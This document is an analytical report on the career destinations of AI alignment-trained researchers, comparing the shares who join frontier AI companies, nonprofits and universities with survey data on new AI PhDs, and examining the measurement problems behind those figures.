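# Where researchers trained in AI alignment go to work, and how far company pay draws them

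## Who counts as an alignment-trained researcher, and how are their destinations measured?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Training programmes usually teach it together with other technical safety research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and control (limiting the harm a model could do if its goals turned out to be wrong). In practice, all of this work is called alignment research. Capabilities research, by contrast, mainly aims to make AI systems more able.

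An alignment-trained researcher is someone who has completed a PhD, a fellowship or a course centred on alignment research. Some take jobs at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Others go to nonprofits, governments or universities, where pay is usually lower. This split determines how much of the field's expertise is inside the companies that build these systems and how much remains outside to check them. It is hard to measure, and the first difficulty is deciding who belongs in the group.

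### Three training routes

The PhD is the slowest route. The 2,595 people who earned a US research doctorate in computer and information sciences in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering. About 85% of them had some or all of their tuition waived.

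An "alignment PhD" is usually a computer science PhD with a thesis on an alignment topic, which makes the group hard to define. BAIR (2026), the AI research lab at Berkeley, lists AI safety among the areas its graduating class worked in, along with robotics, computer vision and AI for healthcare. People could reasonably disagree about whether a thesis on how language models reason, for example, counts as safety research.

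Funders define the group more precisely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, offers *Technical PhD Fellowships* that pay five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. They are for students who plan to work on "AI existential safety", which the institute defines as research on how AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects and on how to prevent that. Work that makes AI systems more competent in general qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the risk. The fellows are a clearly defined group but a tiny one, with only 15 named from the classes of 2022 to 2025. The institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

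An independent fellowship is a paid, mentored research placement that lasts several months and is run by a body that is not an AI company. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, has 631 alumni. Its next cohort runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. MATS accepts technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, but admission is competitive, with about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, 40% of respondents held a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. The first cohort met in the winter of 2021–22, so most people finishing a PhD in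 2026 started it before the programme existed.

AI companies run similar placements themselves. Anthropic's fellowship funds and mentors people for four months, "regardless of previous experience", on empirical projects that fit its research priorities. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, compared with $6,400 at MATS and about $3,300 for a Future of Life Institute PhD fellow. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, since MATS also provides housing and meals and the institute pays tuition. Still, a company can offer researchers more than other funders do even before they take a permanent job. It is unclear how much this matters to them, since 30% of the MATS alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend.

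Training courses take weeks and teach research or engineering skills. ARENA, a course in London, ran its eighth round over five weeks in May and June 2026. The first week was an optional refresher, and ARENA housed the participants. The round drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of them held or were pursuing a doctorate, eight a master's and six a bachelor's. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

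These routes overlap a good deal. Eight of the 26 ARENA participants were doctoral students when they arrived, and another eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. ARENA also says that some of its past participants went on to become MATS fellows. Adding up the alumni of different programmes would therefore count some people two or three times.

### Employers, and the difference between "in safety" and "outside a company"

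For interviews about what employers look for, MATS sorted AI safety organisations into labs (mainly the AI companies), nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Its own mentors come from most of these categories. MATS has listed mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, the think tank RAND, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Universities also belong on the list because they employ postdocs and professors.

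The remaining researchers have no employer and live on grants while doing research on their own. Among the early MATS cohorts, 29% of respondents in 2024 selected "Conducting alignment research independently". A survey that listed only employers would have had no option for them.

Published figures often show what people work on but not who pays for it. On its website MATS reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", with no breakdown by sector, so the figure doesn't show how many stayed out of the AI companies. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked whether its category "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" included safety roles at the companies, MATS replied that alumni on company safety teams had generally ticked it. If an entire cohort joined Anthropic's safety teams, 100% would count as working in safety, though none would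 work outside a company. A postdoc who builds better image generators would count as working outside a company but not in safety.

Some funders care strongly about the second measure. Future of Life Institute fellows agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to charity if they join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing, "even on a safety team". Such a move would raise MATS's headline figure, but the institute says it does net harm because these companies are racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong binding regulation.

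The line between safety and capabilities work is also blurry, at least when people classify themselves. Three early MATS alumni ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities", but only one obviously fits that category. According to MATS, that person was on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model), another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at a startup incubator working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

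### How a destination share is built

A destination share is the percentage of a group of graduates or alumni who work in a given sector. Calculating it involves several choices, each of which can change the result.

The measured share depends on which alumni are counted. MATS first published a figure of 7% for alumni working on capabilities, then corrected it to 1.4%. Five people had ticked the box for capabilities work, but two had not completed the programme within the period under study, and two more had answered in September 2024, after the data for the statistics had closed. That left one person out of 72. Including the two late answers would have given 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead, because other alumni who had also answered late were still left out. The correction seems right, but it cut the published share by four-fifths solely by changing who was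 counted. MATS also advertised "about 80% of alumni" for its summer 2026 round and 75% of pre-2026 alumni for its winter 2027 round. These figures describe different groups, so it would be rash to infer a decline from them.

The timing of a survey matters about as much. The official benchmark for American PhDs is NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, which universities give to students when they apply to graduate, so it records their plans. NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2023) covers people who already hold a US doctorate in science, engineering or health, and records their employment in a single week. For the round published in 2023, that was the week of 1 February 2021. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* collects its data from university departments in the US and Canada, which can report only the jobs they know about.

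The alignment programmes survey their participants at different times. ARENA surveyed its participants on the last day of the course. After an extension phase in 2024, MATS surveyed 16 fellows as they left and then 18 about five months later. Its larger alumni survey that year combined people who had left less than a year earlier with others who had left about two years earlier.

Results depend on whether a survey records people's first position after training or their current one. ARENA's alumni have gone on to MATS and other fellowships, and to jobs at METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Someone who did a fellowship and then took one of those jobs counts as a fellow by first position and as a nonprofit or government employee by current position. The same problem arises with MATS, because a fellow on a 12-month extension is still living on a MATS stipend long after the main programme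 has ended. Surveys of first positions will tend to find more people in further training, and fewer in settled jobs, than surveys of current positions.

The reported share working in safety also depends on the denominator, which is usually known outcomes, meaning the graduates or alumni whose employer the survey could establish. This excludes people who never replied, so the result is reliable only if they resemble those who did. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 50 of them answer its survey, and 40 of those 50 work in safety. The programme reports 80%. If none of the other 50 work in safety, the true share is 40%, and if all of them do, it is 90%. These are the worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values the share could take given the unknown outcomes.

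The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people whose outcomes are unknown, here 50 percentage points. The *Survey of Earned Doctorates* got answers from 91.5% of the 58,131 people who received a US research doctorate in 2024, after following up with non-respondents by email, post, text message and telephone. Non-response alone therefore puts its bounds 8.5 points apart, or slightly more on questions that some respondents skipped. The 2024 MATS survey got answers from 46% of alumni, so its bounds are 54 points apart.

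The true shares probably lie between these extremes. According to an analysis of the MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents, an opt-in survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni. That seems plausible, since people who have left the field have less reason to respond, and it suggests that the reported shares are too high. The doctorate census has less of this problem. Half of its non-respondents came from 20 of the 459 institutions, which looks more like inconsistent survey administration at a few universities than graduates choosing not to report bad outcomes.

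The same MATS analysis also treats a missing answer as a "no", which lowers the shares among people who returned the form. Its cohorts are as small as four people, where one person shifts a share by 25 percentage points. Its categories overlap, so they don't divide alumni by sector. For one cohort of 18, the table has 94% at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab.

Looking people up is one way to get around non-response. MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. This leaves fewer alumni whose workplaces are unknown and so narrows the bounds, but someone at MATS has to decide from a job title whether the work counts as safety, and people with no public profile are still missed.

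### A destination is not an effect

Even a perfectly measured destination share wouldn't show what effect the training had, because some alumni would have reached the same job without it. At the end of ARENA's 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time positions in AI safety or alignment due to start within four months, and all six had confirmed their offers before the course began. They belong in the destination share, but they aren't evidence that ARENA found them jobs, though the course may have made them better at the work. Two other participants were in hiring processes that ARENA attributed directly to their taking part in the course, which is better evidence of an effect.

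Selection makes the difference larger. ARENA chooses applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety over general AI development, and the Future of Life Institute funds students who already plan to do this research. A programme that selects people this way will have a high share of participants who go on to work in AI safety, even if its training has no effect on their choice.

Programmes try to estimate their effect by asking alumni what would have happened otherwise. Of the respondents to the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress through job applications. The first figure includes people who answered only "possibly", which makes it weaker evidence of an effect. People are also bad at judging what they would have done otherwise, and the analysis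 of the 2025 survey treats such answers as the alumni's subjective view. One respondent in 2024 wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and was unsure whether this was a good thing.

A programme might also change the sector a person works in without changing the field. A fellow who was always going to work on safety may spend three months with a mentor from Anthropic and end up there instead of at a university. That would raise the share of fellows working at companies but not the share working in safety. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test than asking the fellows themselves, and there are enough applicants to do this, since about 600 people reached the last stage of selection for MATS's roughly 120 places in summer 2026. None of the alumni surveys described above tracked rejected applicants.

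## Is industry still taking a growing share of new AI PhDs?

New AI PhDs in the US and Canada are the closest large comparison group for judging whether alignment programmes send unusually many people to companies. The share going into industry rose from 49% in 2010 to 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024. It probably partly recovered in 2025, but the figures for that year cover all computing PhDs and don't separate out AI.

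### How the survey counts AI PhDs

The AI figures come from the Taulbee Survey, in which university departments report where their new PhDs went. It has run every year since 1974 and covers computer science, computer engineering and information. Siek and Batten (2025), in *Taulbee Survey 2024*, call it the main source of information on the employment of new computing PhDs.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its employment series from this survey. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, which charts an earlier edition, the series includes only people who specialised in AI, graduated in the year in question from a department that answered the survey, and found a job in industry, academia or government.

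The totals are therefore not a count of all new AI PhDs. The Computing Research Association got answers from 182 departments in 2022 and only 157 in 2024, when its response rate fell to 50%. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% over those two years, from 362 to 442, but this is the growth in the number that passed the filters. Real growth may have been faster, since fewer departments were reporting. (The response rate recovered to 62% in 2025, but only because the association cut its list from 314 departments to 226. The number that answered fell again, to 141.)

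When departments stop answering the survey, a share is affected less than a total. The share is biased only if those departments send their graduates to different places from the departments that still answer.

### Up to 77%, then down to 65%

The table gives selected years of the AI series. The government column is what remains of each total after subtracting the other two sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
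|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 132 | 56% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Industry's share of new AI PhDs rose less steadily than comparing only the first and last years would suggest. It was already 66% in 2012, fell ten points the next year, and was 69% in 2021. Some early years had only about 130 graduates, so chance could move the share by several points. From 2012 to 2021 as a whole, 1,277 of 1,911 graduates, or 67%, went into industry. Compared with that average, 2022 is unusual and 2024 looks fairly normal.

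Some of the long rise seems specific to AI. Among computing PhDs with a definite job, the share going to industry rose 2.5 points, from 68.8% in 2013 to 71.3% in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), which uses the federal survey of new doctorates. Industry's share of AI PhDs rose about 16 points over the same decade. But that share was low in 2013, and starting from 2012 would cut the rise to six points.

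Industry's share of new AI PhDs has fallen by 12 points since 2022, which is too much to put down to chance. With groups of this size, random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about three points between two years.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs has fallen from 77% to 65% since 2022, although the number going to industry rose slightly, from 280 to 288. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 (83%) went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. The number going to academia rose from 79 to 145, and academia's share rose from 22% to 33%. Stanford HAI reports the fall in industry's share correctly within its chapter, but its headline is that the share "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia. The chapter also describes academia's share as "nearly doubling", which is true only of the number.

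### Why 2024 has two figures

The AI Index gives industry's share in 2024 as 65% in the text and 62.75% in the chart beside it. Both are correct, but they use different denominators. The text divides the 288 people in industry by the 442 who worked in one of the three sectors. The chart also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or had some "other" status. Stanford HAI doesn't print this larger total, but 288 is 62.75% of 459, so there must have been 17 people in those additional groups.

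Industry's share fell between 2021 and 2024 on both denominators, from 69% to 65% on the narrow one and from 65.4% to 62.75% on the wide one. Mixing the two can hide the fall, because the wide figure for 2021, which Stanford HAI gave in an earlier edition, is almost the same as the narrow figure for 2024. The choice of denominator also affects the long-run rise. That earlier edition put industry's share in 2011 at 40.9%, whereas the counts for the three sectors give 48%, so the gain between 2011 and 2024 was either 22 points or 17.

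The same choice probably explains why TIME magazine charted industry's share for 2022 at 73% instead of 77%. The 280 people in industry would be 73% of about 383 graduates, which would leave about 20 outside the three sectors, close to the 17 implied for both 2021 and 2024. Or TIME may have used an earlier edition with slightly different counts.

### The rebound in 2025

The newest figures are in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, and cover US-awarded PhDs in all computing fields. The trend figures come from a constant group of up to 63 departments that reported every year from 2020. Among graduates whose jobs these departments knew, 63.1% went to industry in 2022. Industry's share dropped to 60.0% the next year and 54.8% the year after that, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. The share going to academia peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and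 fell to 33.1% in 2025.

Using a constant group is an improvement because earlier editions pooled whichever departments answered each year, so a change in who responded could look like a change in where graduates went. Using the older method, *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (Hazenbush, 2024) reported that the share taking industry jobs in North America fell five points in one year, from 62.5% of the 2021–22 graduates to 57.5% of the 2022–23 graduates. The constant group shows a fall of three points. That figure isn't limited to North American jobs, so the two definitions differ a little, but some of the larger fall may have come from a change in respondents.

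The association sums up the constant group by comparing industry's share in 2020 (60.4%) with its share in 2025 (61.4%). The share changed little between those two years, but the comparison leaves out that it fell eight points and then recovered nearly seven in between.

Across all US departments that responded in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 graduates with known outcomes (61.7%) went to industry. The departments didn't know the outcomes of another 578, or 28% of all 2,093 graduates. Industry's share is therefore between 45%, if none of those 578 went to industry, and 72%, if all of them did. It is probably in the upper half of that range, because departments can use publications to keep track of graduates who stay in academia and more easily lose touch with those who leave. However, they may also lose track of graduates who are still looking for work.

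These bounds are wide enough to contain the whole rebound. But if departments lose track of the same kinds of people every year, the error is roughly the same each year and mostly cancels out when comparing years, which makes the direction of the change more reliable than the level.

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 figure for AI PhDs alone. The tables in the Computing Research Association's *Appendix* now list specialities and employers separately, so they don't show which employers hired the AI graduates. Computing PhDs as a whole are an imperfect stand-in, because Inside Higher Ed reported that only 28% of them were in AI and machine learning in 2022–23. Still, industry's share of both groups fell between 2022 and 2024. If its share of AI PhDs also rebounded, as its share of all computing PhDs did, it would be in the high 60s in 2025 on the wider denominator. That is a guess, but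 it seems better than assuming that the fall continued.

### Postdocs and the meaning of "academia"

"Academia" in these series almost certainly includes postdocs, the temporary research posts that usually follow a PhD. This matters because a graduate who takes a postdoc has put off the choice between a university career and a company. The Taulbee table of employers has rows for academia, industry, government, self-employment or other work, and unemployment, but none for postdocs, and the association treats postdocs as a faculty role elsewhere in the survey.

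The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates collects its answers from graduates, so it is a useful check on what departments report in the Taulbee survey. In 2023, 69.5% of computing PhDs with definite jobs were going to industry and 22.3% to academia, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*. In the 2024 edition of the same table, industry was down to 63.0% and academia up to 30.3%. Industry's share fell by five to seven points in both surveys between 2023 and 2024, so the fall is unlikely to be due only to who filled in the Taulbee form.

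Those percentages leave out postdocs. The share of all respondents with definite postdoc plans rose from 16.0% to 19.6% over the same year. Adding postdocs to academia changes the picture a good deal:

| Computing PhDs with definite plans | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, postdocs left out | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Industry, postdocs counted as academia | 55% | 47% |
| Academia, postdocs counted as academia | 38% | 48% |

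On the broader definition, academia was slightly ahead of industry in 2024. This somewhat overstates academia's share, because some postdocs work in government laboratories or companies, but it shows how much academia relies on temporary posts to compete with industry. The percentages imply that the number of people with postdoc plans rose by about 115 between the two years. The number going to tenure-track faculty jobs, which can become permanent, rose by about 60, and the number going to other academic jobs rose by about 40. Postdocs therefore made up just over half of academia's gain.

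If AI PhDs followed the same pattern, perhaps half of the 66 extra AI graduates who went into academia between 2022 and 2024 took postdocs. Some of them will become professors. In 2025, departments reported the previous positions of 218 assistant professors, of whom 38% had just finished a postdoc and only 17% came straight from a PhD, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Other postdocs will later move to companies, which a survey of first jobs won't record.

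### Explanations for the swings

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn against drawing strong conclusions from computing PhDs' employment between 2021 and 2023, because the pandemic affected hiring. Many universities froze hiring in 2020–21 while technology companies expanded, so some graduates who would otherwise have become faculty may have gone to industry.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs peaked in 2022 because companies hired more of them. The number going to industry rose from 195 in 2021 to 280 in 2022, while the number going to academia fell only slightly, from 84 to 79. The share of doctorate recipients in all fields who took private-sector jobs also rose that year, by 4.4 percentage points, compared with eight points for AI PhDs. Perhaps half of the rise in AI was therefore part of a general shift towards companies that was always likely to fade.

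The decline from an earlier peak doesn't fully explain 2024, when industry hired the same number of AI PhDs as two years earlier from a larger pool of graduates. The federal survey suggests that companies were hiring fewer new computing PhDs. Between 2023 and 2024, the number with definite plans to go to industry fell from about 880 to about 800, even though more graduates answered the survey. The proportion with any definite job fell from 62.0% to 56.5%, and the proportion still looking for work or study rose from 20.2% to 22.0%. A growing preference for universities wouldn't obviously explain why more graduates were still looking.

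Stanford HAI says the shift challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities to companies, which Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) links to high pay. But a weak job market could produce the same numbers without making universities any more attractive. The rebound a year later fits that explanation better than a lasting change in what graduates want.

The Computing Research Association does not explain the rebound it reports. Across the same group of departments, computer science doctorates rose by 16% in 2025. The association also found fewer tenure-track faculty at every rank than a year before. If the number of known outcomes grew as fast as the number of doctorates, academia hired about 4% fewer new PhDs than in 2024 and industry about 30% more. This rough calculation suggests that the share going to industry rose mostly because companies resumed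 hiring, and that changes at universities had little effect.

University departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts. The most common reason they gave for unfilled posts of all kinds was that candidates had turned down their offers (45 of 98 answers). Some of those candidates presumably chose another university, so this figure doesn't measure how many preferred a company.

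### Professors who leave for companies

First jobs are also a poor measure of brain drain, because the term usually refers to established researchers leaving academia. A university could hire more new PhDs every year and still lose its best-known professors.

The Taulbee data on departures suggest that few computing faculty leave academia mid-career. In 2025, departments reported losing 267 faculty members, of whom 105 retired, 101 moved to another academic post and 20 took a non-academic job. The association calls the last group departures to industry, but the category would also include government and nonprofit jobs. The survey's departments employ more than 5,000 faculty, researchers and postdocs, so fewer than one in 200 left for a non-academic job that year.

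More people moved in the other direction. The departments reported hiring 55 people from industry in 2025, or 13% of new hires whose origin they gave. The two groups may not be comparable, since most of those hired from industry took teaching or other non-tenure-track posts, and the survey doesn't give the rank of those who left.

These numbers cover all computing faculty, and companies have more reason to recruit a leading AI professor than, say, a specialist in computing education. If all 20 people who left were AI researchers, AI groups lost a much larger share of their faculty than the average for computing as a whole. The survey also wouldn't record a professor who kept a university post while spending most of the week at a company, unless the department listed them among the 11 people who switched to part-time.

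Neither survey includes PhDs from British universities, although London is home to ARENA and one of the two MATS offices. Taulbee covers only the US and Canada, and the federal survey covers only the US. Their results for US graduates mostly describe the US job market, since 93% of those with known locations in 2025 had stayed in the country. Canada's graduates moved abroad more often. Of the 73 with known locations, 36 had stayed in Canada and 21 had moved to the US. Among Canadian graduates with known outcomes, 62% went into industry, almost the same share as in the US. But departments had lost track of nearly half their graduates, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

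## Where do PhD graduates who worked on alignment go?

Nobody appears to have published a count of where alignment PhDs end up. The surveys behind the AI figures don't treat alignment as a separate speciality, so they can't provide one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the nearest thing, a quick analysis of more than 600 people who mentioned an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. It found that most of those now working in AI safety were at nonprofits. But fellowship alumni are a different group, and many have no PhD.

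The remaining sources are the lists that university groups and funders publish of their own graduates and fellows. Only one, from Berkeley, is complete enough to show what share went to each type of employer. Of the 15 people on it, seven work at companies, five at nonprofits and three at universities. That sample is too small to show whether alignment PhDs go to companies less often than other AI PhDs, though they do seem to go to nonprofits much more often.

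### Fifteen former students from Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at UC Berkeley. In September 2026, its *Our People* page listed 15 former PhD students and gave a job for each. It also gave departure dates for some of them, all between 2017 and 2024.

Four of the 15 work at frontier AI companies: Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins at OpenAI. None is at Anthropic. Three more work at other companies: Smitha Milli at Meta, Thanard Kurutach at the self-driving car company Cruise, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who runs Hortus AI. Some people would count Meta as a frontier company too, which would make five. CHAI lists Shah and Toyer on safety teams but doesn't give a team for Dennis or Watkins, so it's unclear how many of the four still work on safety.

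The five graduates at nonprofits all work for AI safety organisations. Adam Gleave founded and leads FAR AI, where Vael Gates also works. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, and Lawrence Chan evaluates language models at METR.

The three professors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fisac at Princeton. Nobody on the list works in government. Government hired only about 2% of new AI PhDs in 2024, and at that rate a group of 15 would usually have no one in government.

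All three professors finished their PhDs by 2020. Of the seven former students whose dates end in 2022 or later, four are at companies and three at nonprofits. Alignment graduates may have turned away from universities as other employers have grown, or the later group may not have had time to become professors, particularly those who did a postdoc first. With only seven people in that group, I wouldn't put much weight on either explanation.

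A count of graduates' destinations probably understates how much professors matter to the field, because professors train other researchers. Hadfield-Menell, for example, advises Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student who appears in *2024 Mentors*, a list from the ERA fellowship programme. Hadfield-Menell also advised Julian Yocum at MIT before Yocum started a PhD at CHAI.

### First jobs and current jobs

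Surveys of new doctorates record first jobs, whereas CHAI's list gives current ones. Four of the 15 are known to have worked in a different sector earlier. CHAI (2021) announced that Gilbert was going to Cornell Tech and Gates to Stanford, both as postdocs. Milli also did a postdoc, and all three have since left academia. Fisac was a research scientist at Waymo, another self-driving car company, before he joined Princeton.

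Other graduates stayed with their first employers. CHAI (2021) reported that Kurutach was joining Cruise and that MIT had appointed Hadfield-Menell, and the 2026 list gives the same employers for both.

If the other 11 haven't changed sector either, six of the 15 graduates took first jobs at companies, four at nonprofits and five in academia. Seven now work at companies, five at nonprofits and three in academia, so academia's share would have fallen from a third to a fifth.

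A job at a company can be temporary. Danqi Chen, who runs a language-model group at Princeton, lists two 2025 graduates who work at Meta and OpenAI but have already accepted assistant professorships elsewhere. Alignment graduates could do the same, though Chen's group isn't an alignment group.

### Fellowship lists contain few outcomes

PhD funding schemes' lists of fellows include little information about jobs, although the schemes select fellows individually and could track them afterwards.

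In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 17 fellows, two more than in August. It gives a post-PhD job for only one, Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Because the other 16 outcomes are unknown, the share who go into academia could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Many of the 16 are probably still students, since the oldest class dates from 2022.

The institute also overwrites old entries. In August it listed Yawen Duan as a Cambridge student in the class of 2023, and by October it listed him as an Oxford student in the class of 2026. Anyone who wants to follow the fellows over time would need to save copies of the list.

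Even a complete record of these fellows might not represent alignment PhDs in general, because the institute's donation pledge probably deters would-be applicants who expect to join an AI company.

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy ran a larger scheme, the Open Phil AI Fellowship, with 33 fellows in its 2019 to 2022 classes. According to its page *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), the foundation budgeted about $1.84 million over five years for the 11 fellows in the 2022 class. The page lists their research interests but not their later jobs.

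Other public pages show where three of the 11 went. Gleave founded FAR AI and Jin is at Toronto. Maksym Andriushchenko finished his PhD in 2024 and now works on AI safety at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. CHAI still lists another three as PhD students, which leaves five with no known outcome.

| List | People | Known employer | Frontier companies | Other companies | Nonprofits | Government | Universities and institutes |
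|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, former PhD students, September 2026 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy, class of 2022, traced through later pages | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute, all classes, October 2026 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Gleave and Jin each appear in two rows. Five of the 11 Open Philanthropy fellows also held Future of Life Institute fellowships, and the two funders split the cost.

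None of the fellows with a known employer works at a company, but this is weak evidence that fellows avoid companies. People who went to companies are harder to trace, because universities and institutes publish pages about their researchers, often with a full career history, and companies mostly don't. If all eight Open Philanthropy fellows without a known employer work at companies, industry's share of that class would be 73%.

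### Comparison with the 65% for AI PhDs

Seven of CHAI's 15 former students (47%) work at companies, compared with 65% of new AI PhDs in 2024. This gap is weak evidence that alignment PhDs are less drawn to industry.

The CHAI sample is small. If 65% of alignment PhDs really went to companies, a random group of 15 would still include seven or fewer company employees about 11% of the time. CHAI's graduates also aren't a random group. They all studied at one university, close to San Francisco's AI companies and in the same city as MATS, and at least one of them joined an organisation that another had founded.

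The less obvious problem is what counts as industry. The Taulbee survey has no row for nonprofits. A department with a graduate at FAR AI has to put that person under industry or under "other", and the 65% leaves out everyone under "other". The choice makes a large difference to CHAI's figures:

| Treatment of nonprofits | Industry's share, current jobs | Industry's share, first known jobs |
|---|---|---|
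| As their own sector | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Left out, as "other" | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Counted as industry | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The Taulbee survey counts first jobs and has no nonprofit category, so its closest match to the 65% is either 55% or 67%. Because 65% falls between those figures, the sample can't support a claim that the share is higher or lower than Taulbee's.

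I think CHAI's former students are more likely to work at nonprofits than AI PhDs in general, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. A third of them work at nonprofits, while only about 17 of 459 new AI PhDs in 2024 (under 4%) fell outside industry, academia and government, and some of those were unemployed. Departments may have recorded some nonprofit jobs as industry, but they would have had to do this for well over 100 people for the two shares to match.

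A fairly small survey could settle the question about companies. If the true shares were 47% and 65%, about 60 alignment PhDs with known jobs would usually be enough to detect the gap. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has surveyed 254 PhD graduates from top US AI universities and found the respondents representative by gender, nationality and country of employment. The harder part for alignment would be agreeing on whom to survey.

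### Who is missing from the list

Scott Emmons did his PhD at Berkeley under Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, but CHAI lists him under "Affiliates" instead of with its alumni. Including him raises the share at companies from 47% to 50%.

Whether some of the people belong on the list is also debatable. Sadigh, Fisac and Kurutach did PhDs that focused heavily on robotics, though Fisac also worked on how a robot can learn what a person wants, which is much closer to alignment. Without these three, six of the remaining 12 are at companies, five are at nonprofits and one is a professor. The share at companies barely changes, but the share who became professors falls from 20% to 8%.

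The funders also define alignment work differently. Open Philanthropy used a looser test than the Future of Life Institute, looking for an interest in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI. Its 2022 class included a student working on the theory of how neural networks learn, which many people wouldn't call alignment.

A bigger problem is that parts of CHAI's page are out of date. Alex Turner is listed as a research scientist at Google DeepMind in one place and as a fourth-year PhD student in another. The page also lists 20 current PhD students, seven of whom started in 2020 or earlier. By September 2026 those seven would have been enrolled for about six years or more, longer than the median for US computing doctorates, so some have probably finished or left. If all seven have left, the share at companies, with Emmons included, would range from 35% if none of them joined a company to 65%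 if all of them did.

### Students who leave before finishing

Some students take a job before they finish, so a count of graduates leaves them out. Chan is a borderline case because CHAI lists him among its alumni, but according to his biography he is still pursuing the PhD while working at METR. One of Open Philanthropy's 2022 Century Fellows withdrew from a doctorate in computer science at Oxford to work at METR. A current PhD student in Danqi Chen's group at Princeton is on leave at Anthropic.

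These three cases are too few to give a rate, and the Princeton student isn't from an alignment group. But two of the three went to the same nonprofit, so companies aren't the only employers that attract people out of a PhD.

Early departures don't necessarily bias the comparison with other AI PhDs, because the Taulbee figures also leave out people who never graduate. They would bias it if alignment students left for companies at a different rate than other AI students, but nobody seems to have measured this. Students on leave are especially hard to classify because they may return and graduate. Until then, a university list will usually show them as students, even if they have worked full-time at a company for a year.

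## Where do people go after independent fellowships and training courses?

Fellowships and courses train far more people than alignment groups at universities. MATS alone has had 631 participants, while CHAI lists 15 former PhD students. Most alumni who answer surveys still work on AI safety months or years after their programme, though many of them have no permanent employer and live on grants, PhD stipends or another fellowship. No programme seems to publish the share of its alumni who join AI companies, so it is unclear whether fellows join them more often than new AI PhDs do.

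### MATS alumni in 2024

Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, about 35 (49%) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", and 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. Together they made up 78% of respondents.

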